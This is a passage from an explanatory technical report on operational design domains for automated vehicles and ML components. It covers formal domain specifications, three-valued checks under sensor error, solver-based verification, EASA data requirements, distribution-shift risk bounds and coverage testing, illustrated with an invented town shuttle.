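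The resulting region can have holes and dents. A simpler method, the convex hull, draws the smallest convex boundary around all the points, filling in any gaps. Christensen and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial domains. They scored each by dividing the area that the derived and true regions shared by the area the two regions covered together. On a banana-shaped domain, their method scored 0.775 and the hull 0.338. On a ring, the scores were almost equal, at 0.892 and 0.898, but the hull had filled in the hole.

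They also tried the method on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose domains they already knew. Over 99% of the test points it admitted belonged to the known domain. But with the threshold set to exclude 10% of records like those collected, it admitted only 59% of the points in the vertical part's domain and 46% of those in the horizontal part's, because the records did not cover large areas of either. In another test, they removed a region from the vertical part's domain and measured how many of the region's points each method wrongly admitted. The hull admitted 54.7% and the new method 4.2%, which fell to 0.55% once the new method had examples of the region to exclude.

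Sparse data in many dimensions are a bigger problem. In a five-dimensional test with a fixed threshold, the overlap was at most 0.029 with the standard bell width and up to 0.591 with a narrower one. A domain for the shuttle would have at least seven dimensions.

A more basic objection is that records of where a system has operated don't show where it is safe. Christensen and colleagues accept this. Unsafe conditions that appear in the data stay in the domain, and safe ones that do not appear are left out. Suppose the shuttle spent a winter driving at 40 km/h on wet nights and by chance never met a pedestrian in a dark coat. Those trips would put the dangerous combination well inside its domain. Labelling the trips as outside the domain would remove the combination, but someone would first have to notice the danger, which is the job of the hazard analysis.

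Christensen and colleagues therefore offer the derived domain as one piece of evidence to support expert work. It could be most useful when compared with a domain written by experts. The comparison can reveal conditions that the experts permit but the records don't cover, so the team has no operating experience to support its claim that the system can run in them. It can also reveal conditions that the experts exclude but that appear often in the records, which means the system has been running outside its domain.

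## Writing the domain so that a machine can check it

Engineers can discuss a domain as a list of conditions in English, but a computer needs a more exact definition. "Light rain" doesn't specify a rainfall rate, and "up to 60 km/h" may or may not include 60. A formal definition turns the list into a predicate, a function that takes a description of a situation and returns true if the situation is inside the domain and false otherwise.

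### The domain as a predicate

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, builds the definition in four steps:

1. List the attributes and give each a type, meaning the set of values it can take. Road type might be "motorway", "regional" or "rural", the presence of pedestrians is true or false, and speed is a real number.
2. Form every possible combination of values, one for each attribute. With D₁ to Dₙ for the types, this set is OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ.
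3. Write statements that each compare one attribute with one value, such as "road type = motorway", and join them with "and" and "not" into a specification.
4. The ODD is the set of combinations for which the specification is true: ODD = {x in OD : Spec(x) = true}.

The specification is a short text that describes the ODD, a usually infinite set of situations. To check whether a vehicle on the road is within its ODD, software measures the current values of the attributes at the vehicle's location and evaluates the specification for those values.

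Shakeri leaves conditional statements to later work, but "and" and "not" can already express simple ones, because "if A then B" means the same as "not (A and not B)". Conditions that involve time are harder because the specification applies to a single moment. One workaround is to make the duration an attribute, such as "seconds since the lane lines were last visible".

Translating English into a formula can introduce errors. Shakeri's example limits a vehicle to motorways without pedestrians "up to speed of 60 km/h", but the formula has speed < 60, so a vehicle travelling at exactly 60 km/h is within the domain as described in English but outside it under the formula.

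### The shuttle's domain in pseudocode

The version below splits the first of the example shuttle's seven original conditions into two, one for mapped streets and one for posted speed limits. It also adds the lower speed limit for rain after dark and a minimum road temperature to exclude ice, which makes ten conditions.

```
domain: example shuttle, version 2
attribute list: town list, version 1
listed but not mentioned below: outside

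street is mapped
posted speed limit  <= 50 km/h
own speed           <= 40 km/h
rain                <= 5 mm/h  (10-minute average at the vehicle)
visibility          >= 150 m
standing water      <= 5 cm
daylight or street lighting
not construction zone
road temperature    >= 3 °C
if rain > 0 mm/h and not daylight then own speed <= 30 km/h
```

"And" joins the last ten lines, so all of them must be true. The third line of the header makes the domain restrictive, so if snowfall is on the town's list, any snow puts the shuttle outside the domain. Shakeri's basic definition is permissive.

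In the three situations below, every attribute that the table leaves out is well within its limit.

| | Dry afternoon | Wet night | Wet afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own speed | 38 km/h | 36 km/h | 35 km/h |
| Measured rain | 0 mm/h | 2.0 mm/h | 4.2 mm/h |
| Light | daylight | street lighting | daylight |
| Inside the domain? | true | false | unknown |

The wet night satisfies the first nine conditions and fails the last, so the shuttle would be inside its domain again if it slowed to 30 km/h. On the wet afternoon, the measured rain is below the limit, so a simple program would return true. But if the rain gauge can be wrong by up to 1.0 mm/h, the true rate is between 3.2 and 5.2 mm/h, and part of that range is above the limit.

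### When the answer is unknown

For an upper limit L, a measurement m and a maximum error e, the condition is

- true if m + e ≤ L;
- false if m − e > L;
- unknown otherwise.

With this gauge, the shuttle can confirm that the rain is within its limit only for readings up to 4.0 mm/h. Readings above 6.0 mm/h show that the rain is over the limit, and readings in between leave the condition unknown. A gauge with an error of 0.2 mm/h would confirm readings up to 4.8 mm/h. This measurement margin is in addition to the margin for worsening weather, which the designers included when they chose 5 mm/h as the limit. A condition is also unknown when a sensor is broken, or when nobody could tell from the camera image whether some cones mark roadworks.

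The evaluator then has to combine three values. "Not" swaps true and false and leaves unknown as it is. "And" and "or" work as follows when at least one part is unknown:

| A | B | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | unknown | unknown | true |
| false | unknown | false | unknown |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

This is Kleene's strong three-valued logic. If any of the shuttle's ten conditions is false, the whole domain is false. If none is false but at least one is unknown, the result is unknown.

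The rule can also expose a badly chosen condition. On a dry night the gauge reads 0, but with an error of up to 1.0 mm/h it cannot rule out drizzle. At 36 km/h the last condition is therefore unknown. Slowing to 28 km/h makes it true whether or not it is raining. But because the gauge has the same error every night, the shuttle can never confirm that it may drive faster than 30 km/h after dark. Its designers need either a sensor that reliably distinguishes dry weather from drizzle or evidence for a threshold above zero.

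Most published definitions have only two values. Shakeri leaves measurement error to later work. The concept paper for OpenODD, by the standards association ASAM, requires the language to place every situation, even an "uncertain" one, either inside or outside the domain. This is compatible with a third value, "unknown", because the real rainfall is either above 5 mm/h or it isn't, even when the evaluator can't establish which.

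If another part of the system needs a yes or no, the safe choice is to count "unknown" as outside the domain, but only after the system has evaluated the whole specification. If the camera software cannot confirm a construction zone and records "construction zone = false", the condition "not construction zone" becomes true, and the shuttle drives into the roadworks.

### Languages for writing domains

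Regulators and computers have to read the same domain, and several groups have tried to write a language that suits both. In 2021 Irvine and colleagues proposed a structured form of English for regulators and system engineers. Schwalb, Irvine and colleagues (2021) followed it with a formal version for programs in *A Two-Level Abstraction ODD Definition Language*. A specification in this version determines, for every situation, whether it is inside the domain. Rabe, in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, describes both languages and notes that neither paper connects the domain to the data developers collect.

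ASAM tried out two kinds of syntax in its concept paper. One treats a domain as a database query that selects the permitted situations from all possible ones. A rule against motorways in the rain is then written "SUITABLE Motorway EXCEPT WHEN Rain". The other uses the notation of a language for test scenarios, and the same rule becomes "keep(weather.rain != none => road != motorway)". The query is easier for a regulator to read, while the scenario notation fits more easily into a test program.

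Work on the standard itself began in August 2022, according to ASAM's project page, and ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 on 3 April 2025, which was still current in April 2026. The standard defines a common data model, which users can write as YAML (a plain-text format that relies on indentation), as a spreadsheet or in the scenario language, and convert between the three. It also covers the target operational domain and the current conditions around a vehicle, so that software can compare either with the ODD. At an ASAM seminar in 2026, Andreas Richter of Volkswagen described an implementation of the standard at MOIA America, the group's autonomous-driving affiliate, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International.

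An ontology is a formal description of kinds of things and the relations between them. If it records that a T-junction is a kind of junction, then a domain that excludes junctions also excludes T-junctions. This works only if every link in the hierarchy means "is a kind of". ASAM found that the links in most existing taxonomies are inconsistent. In PAS 1883, for example, "surface" comes under "drivable area", but a surface is not a kind of drivable area. Some things also belong in several categories. Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020) gives the example of a dog, which is a domestic animal, a small or medium-sized animal, and an animal commonly found on British roads.

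A team can also use an existing programming tool. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) presents ISO's taxonomy as a template in Pkl, a language Apple developed for configuration files. Developers fill in the template for their own system, and Pkl checks the values. When Skoglund and colleagues entered a speed limit of 31 in a template that allowed at most 30, Pkl rejected the file and printed the line containing the broken rule.

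| Representation | What it can express | What a machine can check |
|---|---|---|
| Irvine and colleagues' structured English | inclusions, exclusions and conditional statements | whether a situation is inside |
| Schwalb and colleagues' formal language | the same, plus adding or removing scenarios, uncertainty and acceptable risk | whether a situation is inside |
| OpenODD | modular rules for inclusion and exclusion, in several formats | depends on separate tools that read the format |
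| Ontologies | kinds of things and their relations | which specific conditions a general rule covers |
| Pkl | types, ranges, defaults and reusable templates | whether a file obeys its template |

Pkl's check is the narrowest in the table. It can show that a domain is properly filled in, but Skoglund and colleagues leave comparing domains and checking a vehicle during operation to future work. They also warn that translating the taxonomy into Pkl requires care, because the code doesn't link parameters to their definitions in the taxonomy.

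### What a solver can check

Once a domain is a logical formula, engineers can give it to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a set of formulas true or proves that there are none. Rafie, Schindler and Rausch (2025), in *VeriODD*, built a tool that translates domains from YAML into input for the solver Z3. The domain in their example, for a parking assistant, requires a parking area longer than 12 m and a curve, and excludes puddles or snow if the parking place is on the hard shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane. For a 13 m space on a curve, on a snow-covered shoulder, Z3 found that no values satisfied both the domain and the description, so the situation was outside the domain. Rafie and colleagues also checked up to 5,000 situations against a domain with 1,000 variables, and the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations.

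The answer "satisfiable" shows only that the situation could be inside the domain. If the description had left out the surface, Z3 could have returned the same answer by choosing a dry one. Two queries give the full three-valued answer. The first checks whether the description is compatible with the domain, and the second checks whether it is compatible with the domain's negation. The situation is inside if only the first is satisfiable, outside if only the second is, and unknown if both are. For the shuttle's wet afternoon, engineers would enter rain as "between 3.2 and 5.2", and both queries would be satisfiable. This method is also more precise than combining values line by line, which gives "unknown" even for "rain ≤ 5 or rain > 5", which is always true.

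#### Contradictions

To check a domain for contradictions, engineers give it to the solver without specifying a situation. Suppose someone copies the condition "own speed ≥ 45 km/h" from a motorway feature into the shuttle's domain. No speed satisfies both this condition and the shuttle's limit of 40 km/h, so the solver reports that the domain is empty. A partial contradiction is harder to find. If the copied condition were "in bus lanes, own speed ≥ 35 km/h", it would rule out bus lanes on wet nights, when the shuttle may drive at no more than 30 km/h. The domain would still pass the check because it would contain other situations. To find such errors, engineers have to check separately each combination they expect to be inside the domain.

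#### One domain inside another

Domain A lies entirely inside domain B if "A and not B" has no solution. For the two versions of the shuttle's domain, the solver would find no situation that is in the new version but not in the original. The new version is therefore narrower, and a safety claim that held throughout the original would also hold throughout the new one. If the check were reversed, the solver would return an example of what the team has removed, such as driving at 36 km/h on a wet night.

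A city can use the same comparison to decide whether a vehicle suits its streets. ASAM's concept paper works through an example:

| | City | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | traffic up to 60 km/h | itself up to 50 km/h |
| Traffic density | low to high | low to medium |
| Road users | no lorries | no cyclists |
| Weather | sun, fog, rain, snow | sun, rain |

The vehicle cannot handle dense traffic, cyclists, fog or snow, so ASAM concludes that it is not permitted to drive itself in the city. Its top speed of 50 km/h does not rule it out, because it can still cope with other vehicles travelling at 60 km/h. But the descriptions of the vehicle and the city both call the attribute "speed", so a program that compared the two numbers would wrongly report a gap.

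The list of gaps is more useful than the overall verdict because an operator can work around some gaps but not others. It can keep the vehicle in its depot during fog and snow, but cyclists are on the streets every day. Comparing a domain with a map can narrow the problem further. The map format described by the NDS Association attaches permissions for automated driving to individual map features, and these can depend on the time of day, so a motorway might have permission only outside peak hours.

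#### Tests

A solver can also produce test cases, because it can return values that satisfy a formula. To get a situation just outside the shuttle's domain, engineers negate one of the ten conditions and keep the other nine. Replacing "rain ≤ 5" with "rain > 5 and rain < 5.5" gives a test in which only the rain is outside its limit, and repeating this for every condition gives ten such tests. Some solutions will make no physical sense, such as Rabe's example of a car crossing a two-lane motorway, unless engineers add rules to exclude them.

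Developers can also use the domain to search an existing library of scenarios, but Connected Places Catapult found that this can leave out valid tests without warning. Suppose a vehicle cannot turn right at roundabouts. The obvious search excludes every scenario that contains both a right turn and a roundabout, including one in which the vehicle turns right at a T-junction and later left at a roundabout, although both manoeuvres are inside the domain. One remedy is to label scenes that have at most one junction each.

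### Errors in a valid file

Many mistakes, such as omitted units, do not stop a program from reading the file. The requirements in ASAM's concept paper make units compulsory, but the paper's general conventions apply standard scientific units when none is given. A limit written as "speed <= 40" would then mean 40 metres per second, or 144 km/h. The shuttle could drive at twice its intended limit and its monitor would still report that it was inside the domain. A rule that speed limits must lie between 0 and 60 km/h would catch the error. In the Pkl template, the maximum speed is 30.0 with no unit, so Pkl can reject 31 but cannot check whether 15 is in kilometres or miles per hour.

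A wrong sign can be just as hard to see. ASAM's paper defines an attribute called "too_cold" in its two trial syntaxes, with a threshold of 20 °C in one and −20 °C in the other. Both definitions are valid code, but the first would prevent a vehicle from running on a mild spring day.

Defaults cause mistakes when someone forgets a value. In the Pkl template, a developer who omits the lane width gets the default of 2.7 m, a limit that nobody on the project chose. Omitting the side of the road on which traffic drives produces an error message, because that field has no default. The names of the two default modes are also easy to confuse. Connected Places Catapult defines a restrictive domain as one that lists what is allowed, but gives an exclusion, "not dirt roads", as an example of restrictive language. Writing "outside" or "inside" for unmentioned conditions, as in the shuttle's header, avoids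 this confusion.

A domain's meaning can also change without anyone editing it. If a new version of the attribute list adds "cloudburst", a domain that permits unmentioned conditions now includes cloudbursts. If the domain instead excludes unmentioned conditions, developers who use it to select tests will skip every scenario with the new attribute, even if the vehicle may meet it on the road. Connected Places Catapult recommends tying each domain to one version of the list and using a migration tool that shows what has changed. It also suggests adding an entry called "other" at each level, so that designers can explicitly exclude, for example, any type of junction that the list does not name.

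### Exact terms that are hard to observe

Some terms have no test that a machine could apply. Irvine (2023) gives examples from the rules of the road, such as "slow down", which does not specify a speed. Designers can fix such terms by choosing a number. "Construction zone" is harder. Designers could define it as any stretch of road with at least three cones or barriers within two metres of the lane, or with a roadworks sign in the previous 200 m. Any two programs given the same cones and signs would then give the same answer. But a camera still has to find the cones, which may be hidden behind a parked van or lying flat in the gutter. The solver accepts whatever value it receives. In the parking example, someone typed "snow_covered" into a file, but a vehicle on the road would have to decide whether grey slush counts as snow.

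ISO's standard does not cover basic test procedures for attributes, so each team must work out how to determine the value of every attribute it uses. Connected Places Catapult suggests restricting domains to conditions that a vehicle can predict before it commits to entering them. A domain that includes multi-lane roads but excludes being overtaken fails this test, because another driver could overtake at any moment. "No active construction zone" passes if the town publishes all its roadworks in advance and the shuttle checks the list before setting off, but fails if repair crews can start work on the route without notice.

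## How the stated domain relates to the training data

A solver can determine whether a situation is inside the example shuttle's domain, but the vision model that detects pedestrians takes images as input. A colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels is an array of about 6.2 million numbers, none of which is the rainfall rate. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels on a large collection of such arrays. How well the model works in rain then depends on which rainy images were in the collection and how many.

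The stated domain uses human terms such as road type and visibility, while the model learns from measurements. The domain is also a set, so a situation is either inside or outside it, however often it occurs. The training data have a distribution, in which dry afternoons may outnumber wet nights by a thousand to one.

An input can therefore be inside the domain and unlike the training data, or the reverse. Suppose the shuttle's developers collected their images between April and September, driving all over the town, including streets that are not on the shuttle's map:

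| | Like the training data | Unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain | a dry June afternoon on a mapped street | a clear December afternoon on the same street, with a low sun and long shadows |
| Outside the domain | a dry June afternoon on an unmapped street | a December street covered in snow |

The December afternoon meets all ten of the shuttle's conditions because none of them concerns the height of the sun, but the model may still miss a pedestrian in a long shadow. The model may work perfectly on the unmapped street, but the safety claim does not apply there. An out-of-distribution detector, which flags inputs unlike the training data, might flag the December afternoon but not the unmapped street. The detector and a check of the domain's conditions therefore can't replace each other.

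### EASA's two domains

EASA, the European aviation regulator, addresses part of this mismatch by defining two domains. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, defines an operational domain for the whole system and a separate operational design domain for the machine learning component inside it. The terms are easy to confuse because SAE's operational design domain applies to a complete driving feature, which makes it closer to EASA's operational domain.

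EASA defines the second domain because a description of the whole system is rarely detailed enough to guide data collection. The component's domain adds parameters such as image brightness and contrast, or the blur from a vibrating camera. Engineers trace each parameter back to its counterpart in the system's domain, if it has one. For the shuttle, "daylight or street lighting" would become a range of image brightness, which would also have to account for glare from oncoming headlights.

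The component's ranges can be narrower than the system's if the model performs well enough only in part of the system's domain. Another part of the system then has to handle the rest. In exceptional cases, a range can be wider to improve the model's performance. For example, the shuttle's developers might train the model on rain of up to 7 mm/h so that the 5 mm/h limit is well inside the data.

EASA's definition of the component's domain includes the distribution of each parameter as well as its range. A component could therefore leave its domain because wet nights had become more common, even if every night stayed within the limits. To detect this, a monitor would need a record of many trips rather than a reading from a single moment.

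The concept paper leaves developers to work out much of how to get from the system's domain to the component's. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a series of documents for doing this and works through them for a collision-avoidance system.

The second issue of EASA's guidance covers AI that assists people or works under their oversight, and only if its models stop learning before approval. In June, EASA (2026) released for comment a proposed third issue that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that may operate with no person present. The agency is also turning the guidance into rules. It proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act, according to its paper for a September conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026).

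### Complete and representative data

EASA requires the data to be complete and representative. Data are complete if they sufficiently cover the component's whole domain, and representative if developers sampled them independently from the right distribution. The training, tuning and test sets must each meet both requirements.

Making the training data representative of the stated domain can conflict with covering every condition in it. If a condition occurs in one image out of 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 images is representative but has about a 90% chance of missing that condition. A set with equal numbers of images from every band of rainfall covers the full range well but contains heavy rain far more often than it occurs in the domain.

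For completeness, EASA suggests dividing the domain into cells and counting the data in each. For representativeness, it suggests standard statistical tests of whether a parameter, such as altitude or time of day, follows the expected distribution. It warns that such parameters may be too superficial for images, because nobody can codify every possible background. Another option is a function that estimates the probability that a data set came from the right distribution, which developers can test on sets whose origin they know. Developers can fill gaps in the data by altering existing images or generating synthetic ones, but EASA says the test set should ideally come from real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate.

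Methods for assessing whether data are complete and representative still depend heavily on expert judgement. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues drew on more than 80 references for *MLEAP Final Report*, a 2024 study for EASA, and tested a selection of methods on aviation tasks that included damage inspection and collision avoidance. They identified more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness, but no method they tested could isolate even a subset of them. The methods gave useful information about tables and images, but not about numerical representations of speech.

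EASA also requires a bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error during development and its error in operation. One formula in the concept paper uses the VC dimension, d, which measures how complicated a pattern a type of model can fit. With N training examples and a probability δ that the bound fails, the formula is

gap < √((d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N)

For a VC dimension of one million and ten million training images, this gives about 0.55. A model with no errors in training might then be wrong on 55% of inputs in operation, so the bound is useless. Reducing it to 0.001 would take about 17 trillion images. EASA accepts that these bounds are often too large for neural networks, and says that developers can use a large separate test set to get bounds that do not depend on the model's complexity. Both kinds of bound hold only if the operational data follow the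 same distribution as the data used to compute them, a condition EASA includes in its definition of generalisation. Even a tight bound computed from the summer images would therefore not apply to operation in December.

### Sorting data by their place in the domain

Aviation engineers also have terms for how individual data points relate to a domain. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes a domain with three groups of parameters. Environmental parameters, such as air temperature, are outside the product. Operational parameters, such as speed and angle of attack, are inside it. System health parameters set out which failures and how much wear the system should be able to handle. Each parameter has a range and, where relevant, a distribution over time. The shuttle's domain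 has no system health parameters, so it doesn't specify whether the safety claim still applies when one camera has failed.

Kaakai and colleagues then sort data into six categories, one of which has two types. The shuttle examples are invented:

| Category | Meaning | Shuttle example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | in the interior of the domain | 1 mm/h of rain on a mild afternoon |
| Edge case | exactly one parameter at its limit | 5 mm/h of rain, with everything else well within limits |
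| Corner case, feasible | at a corner of the domain where limits meet | 5 mm/h of rain with 150 m visibility |
| Corner case, infeasible | extreme values whose combination is outside the domain | 40 km/h in 5 mm/h of rain after dark |
| Outlier | outside the domain | 8 mm/h of rain |
| Inlier | appears to be inside because of a data error | 8 mm/h of rain, recorded in centimetres and read as 0.8 mm/h |
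| Novelty | inside only because the domain lacks a parameter | ice on a clear morning, before the domain had a minimum road temperature |

EASA uses many of the same terms but defines edge and corner cases by how rarely they occur. Under its definition, a road temperature of 45 °C could be an edge case for the shuttle, although the domain has no upper temperature limit. Two teams could therefore test different things and both report that they had tested the edge cases.

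An input's category depends on which domain it is compared with. In their main example, Kaakai and colleagues consider a machine learning component for take-off. Its domain, Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 ft, comes from what the aircraft needs to do. There are too few recorded take-offs below sea level to train on, so the researchers restrict the model inside the component to altitudes of at least 0 ft. A take-off at Mach 0.4 and −1,300 ft is then a feasible corner case for the component but an outlier for the model. The component has to recognise such inputs and keep them from the model.

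The example also includes two kinds of mistake. Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so operation might show that the limit should have been Mach 0.5. Take-offs between those speeds would be outliers that should have been inside the domain. The opposite mistake occurs because the domain ignores air temperature. In warmer air, an input of Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft can lead the model to produce a response suited to Mach 0.225. The speed and altitude are both within the limits, so checking them would not reveal the error.

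Such novelties are the hardest category to handle. Kaakai and colleagues point out that if engineers knew how to detect one during operation, they would already have added the missing parameter to the domain. A monitor can catch the cases where the model's output goes out of range. Otherwise, the main defence is to draw up the list of parameters carefully before training.

The scheme organises an analysis, and Kaakai and colleagues give no measurements of how many errors it prevents. They developed it with a joint committee of SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, and expect validation to come largely from the committee's consensus and eventual approval by regulators.

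### Whose domain is it?

Listing more parameters may not help if the model fails for reasons that no human would list. Ryan and McDermid make this case in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (2024), a position paper from the University of York. With a conventional machine, they argue, engineers can build parts for a known range of temperatures, simple sensors can detect when conditions leave that range, and a human operator understands the surroundings in much the same way as the designers did. An autonomous system that relies on machine learning has no parts with such predictable limits and no such operator. The conditions in which its model works may have little to do with the ones people wrote down.

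One of their examples is a photograph of a building with street art on it, which the object detector YOLOv5 labelled as a bus. No attribute for weather, light or road type would exclude that building. They also warn against assuming that rain and fog, which are hard for people, are equally hard for a model. In their view, refining the written domain and adding more data and edge cases will at best "plug a few more holes" and may give a team false confidence.

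Ryan and McDermid propose that developers spend the effort on examining the trained model to find its actual domain. If that domain has gaps, the team would first look for a remedy elsewhere in the system, and would retrain only if a gap was dangerous and nothing else dealt with it more effectively. Ryan and McDermid are unsure how feasible this is. Someone would have to translate numerical patterns in the model into conditions that a safety engineer can use, and retraining could change the actual domain and invalidate the analysis.

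A good reply is that a team needs a written domain before it has a model to examine. Galibert and colleagues use the written domain to specify in advance which data to collect, then use the trained model's errors to work out how to correct the data set. A town also has to decide whether the shuttle may run on a wet night, and it could not do so from a description of the model's internal features. Ryan and McDermid's own process starts from a domain written by people, so the disagreement is mostly about what to work on next.

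Their other example, the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test vehicle killed a pedestrian, supports their case less well. The system kept reclassifying the woman, who was pushing a bicycle, and lost track of her path. But someone pushing a bicycle across a road is easy to describe, and a better written list could have included it.

A shuttle might brake hard for a bus painted as street art on a dry afternoon, even though every written condition of its domain is met. Meeting those conditions is no evidence that the model works, so test engineers need to search for failures inside the domain as well as at its limits. The limits are still necessary to determine whether a failure counts against the safety claim, as this one would because the domain included that afternoon.

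### When only the mix of conditions changes

A model's error rate can rise even if every condition in operation also appears in the training data. Suppose the shuttle's model misses 0.1% of pedestrians in dry weather and 2% in rain, and rain makes up 2% of the data. The average error is

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 2% = 0.138%

The operator then moves the shuttle to a wetter town, where it rains 20% of the time but never more than 5 mm/h:

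0.80 × 0.1% + 0.20 × 2% = 0.48%

In the new town, the same model misses about three and a half times as many pedestrians as before, although the shuttle has not left its domain. Rain accounted for 29% of the misses in the data and accounts for 83% there.

There is a general limit on how much worse the average can get. For each condition i, let pᵢ be its share of the data, qᵢ its share of operation and eᵢ the model's error in it. If the errors within each condition stay the same,

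new risk = Σ qᵢeᵢ = Σ (qᵢ/pᵢ) × pᵢeᵢ ≤ r × old risk

where r is the largest of the ratios qᵢ/pᵢ. For rain the ratio is 0.20/0.02 = 10, and for dry weather it is 0.80/0.98, or about 0.8. The new risk is therefore at most 10 × 0.138% = 1.38%.

The actual figure of 0.48% is well below the bound because most of the original errors happened in dry weather. If they had all happened in rain, the risk would have risen by the full factor of ten. The bound is useful when a team knows the overall error and the frequencies but has not measured the error in each condition. With those measurements, the team can calculate the new average directly.

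The bound fails for conditions that are missing from the data. If the data contained no rain, pᵢ would be zero and the ratio would be infinite. The measured error would be 0.1%, but the true error in the wetter town could be anywhere from 0.08%, if the model made no mistakes in rain, to 20.08%, if it missed everyone. A trace of rain in the data hardly helps. If one image in 10,000 showed rain, the ratio would be 2,000, and the bound would be 2,000 times 0.1%, or 200%.

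A condition missing from the training data is easy to overlook when it falls within a broader category that is present. Suppose all the rain in the original data fell by day, half the rain in the new town falls after dark, and the model misses 12% of pedestrians on wet nights. The average error in rain is then 7%, and the overall error is 0.80 × 0.1% + 0.20 × 7% = 1.48%, which is above the supposed maximum of 1.38%. The arithmetic behind that maximum was correct, but it assumed that the error in rain would stay the same, and "rain" was too coarse a category for that to hold.

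A test set that matches the original mix also gives a poor estimate for the wetter town. Out of 10,000 test examples, only 200 would involve rain, with about four misses among them. With so few examples, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate in rain runs from about 0.5% to 5%, so the overall error rate in the new town could be anywhere from roughly 0.2% to 1.1%. Testing on 5,000 examples in rain and 5,000 in dry weather, then weighting the error rate in each condition by how often that condition occurs in the new town, would narrow the range to roughly 0.4% to 0.6%. Developers would still need a second test set that is representative in EASA's sense, because it rains in half of the evenly split examples but only a fifth of the time in operation.

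## Measuring how much of the domain the data and tests cover

Coverage is the share of a domain's parts that data or tests have reached, given a stated way of dividing the domain. If a team divides it only into rain and dry weather, the team can easily check that both parts contain enough examples. Adding light, speed and road temperature multiplies the parts, and soon most of them contain no examples.

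In ordinary software, coverage usually means the share of the code that the tests have run. This measure is of little use for a neural network, because nearly every input goes through the same calculations and one image can run almost all the code. Teams therefore measure how much of the domain their data and tests cover. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes one metric by de Gelder and colleagues for how much of the domain a set of recorded scenarios covers, and another for how much of the recorded driving fits a catalogue of scenario types. Tests could cover every type in the catalogue even if a tenth of real driving fit none of them.

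### Dividing the domain into cells

Measuring coverage takes five steps:

1. Divide each attribute into ranges, called bins.
2. Remove combinations that cannot occur or that the domain excludes.
3. Choose a coverage measure.
4. Count what the data or tests have reached.
5. Collect data or run tests to fill the gaps.

For the example shuttle, a team might use six attributes from the domain and two that describe the traffic around it:

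| Attribute | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain (mm/h) | none | up to 1 | 1–3 | 3–5 |
| Own speed (km/h) | 0–10 | 10–20 | 20–30 | 30–40 |
| Light | high sun | low sun | overcast | street lighting |
| Visibility (m) | 150–300 | 300–600 | 600–1,000 | over 1,000 |
| Standing water (cm) | none | up to 1 | 1–3 | 3–5 |
| Road temperature (°C) | 3–10 | 10–20 | 20–35 | over 35 |
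| Pedestrians nearby | none | one | 2–5 | over 5 |
| Gap to vehicle behind (m) | up to 10 | 10–25 | 25–50 | over 50 |

A cell is a combination of one bin from each attribute. Eight attributes with four bins each give 4⁸ = 65,536 cells. The shuttle may not exceed 30 km/h in rain after dark, which excludes every cell that combines any of the three rain bins with the dark bin and the top speed bin. That removes 3 × 4⁵ = 3,072 cells and leaves 62,464. At ten minutes per test, testing each remaining cell once would take more than a year of continuous driving.

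Mistakes in the second step are hard to find later. If someone wrongly removes the combination of low sun and heavy rain as physically impossible, nobody will test it, and the coverage score will go up.

Some coverage measures don't use bins. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reviews two that Hirschle and colleagues examined. One draws a convex hull around the data, so new data inside the hull adds no coverage, even where the hull was empty. The other places a sphere around each data point and adds up the volumes. Because the spheres can overlap, coverage can exceed 100%.

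### Covering pairs instead of cells

A cheaper option is to cover every pair of bins from different attributes, such as 3–5 mm/h of rain with low sun. Eight attributes form 28 pairs of attributes with 16 combinations each, or 448 pairs of bins. The same counting works for triples:

| What to cover | Number | Covered by one test | Minimum number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 448 | 28 | at least 16 |
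| Triples | 3,584 | 56 | at least 64 |
| Cells | 65,536 | 1 | 65,536 |

These figures are for the full grid, before any removals. The speed limit on wet nights rules out three triples but no pairs. Sixteen tests would be enough for the pairs only if no pair occurred twice, which is possible with five attributes but not with eight. In practice, two or three dozen tests are enough. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several programs that generate such test sets, including ACTS and PICT.

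Pairwise tests can miss any failure that needs three conditions at once. For example, before its designers lowered the speed limit, the shuttle failed to stop on a wet night at 40 km/h. Tests on a wet night at 20 km/h, a wet afternoon at 40 km/h and a dry night at 40 km/h would cover all three pairs of conditions but miss this failure. A set of 24 tests can cover at most 24 of the 64 combinations of rain, light and speed, and fewer than one in 2,700 of all cells.

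How much this matters depends on how many conditions a typical failure needs. For conventional software, published estimates vary widely. *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (2016) cites research in which testing all pairs would find 70% of faults, all triples 90%, and all combinations of six every fault in the systems examined. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023) puts the share for pairs at about half. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) reports that, in train-control software into which researchers had inserted faults, pairs found 52% on average and combinations of four only 60%. A likely reason for these low figures is that the software's behaviour depends on timing and on exact continuous values, which a set of bins leaves out.

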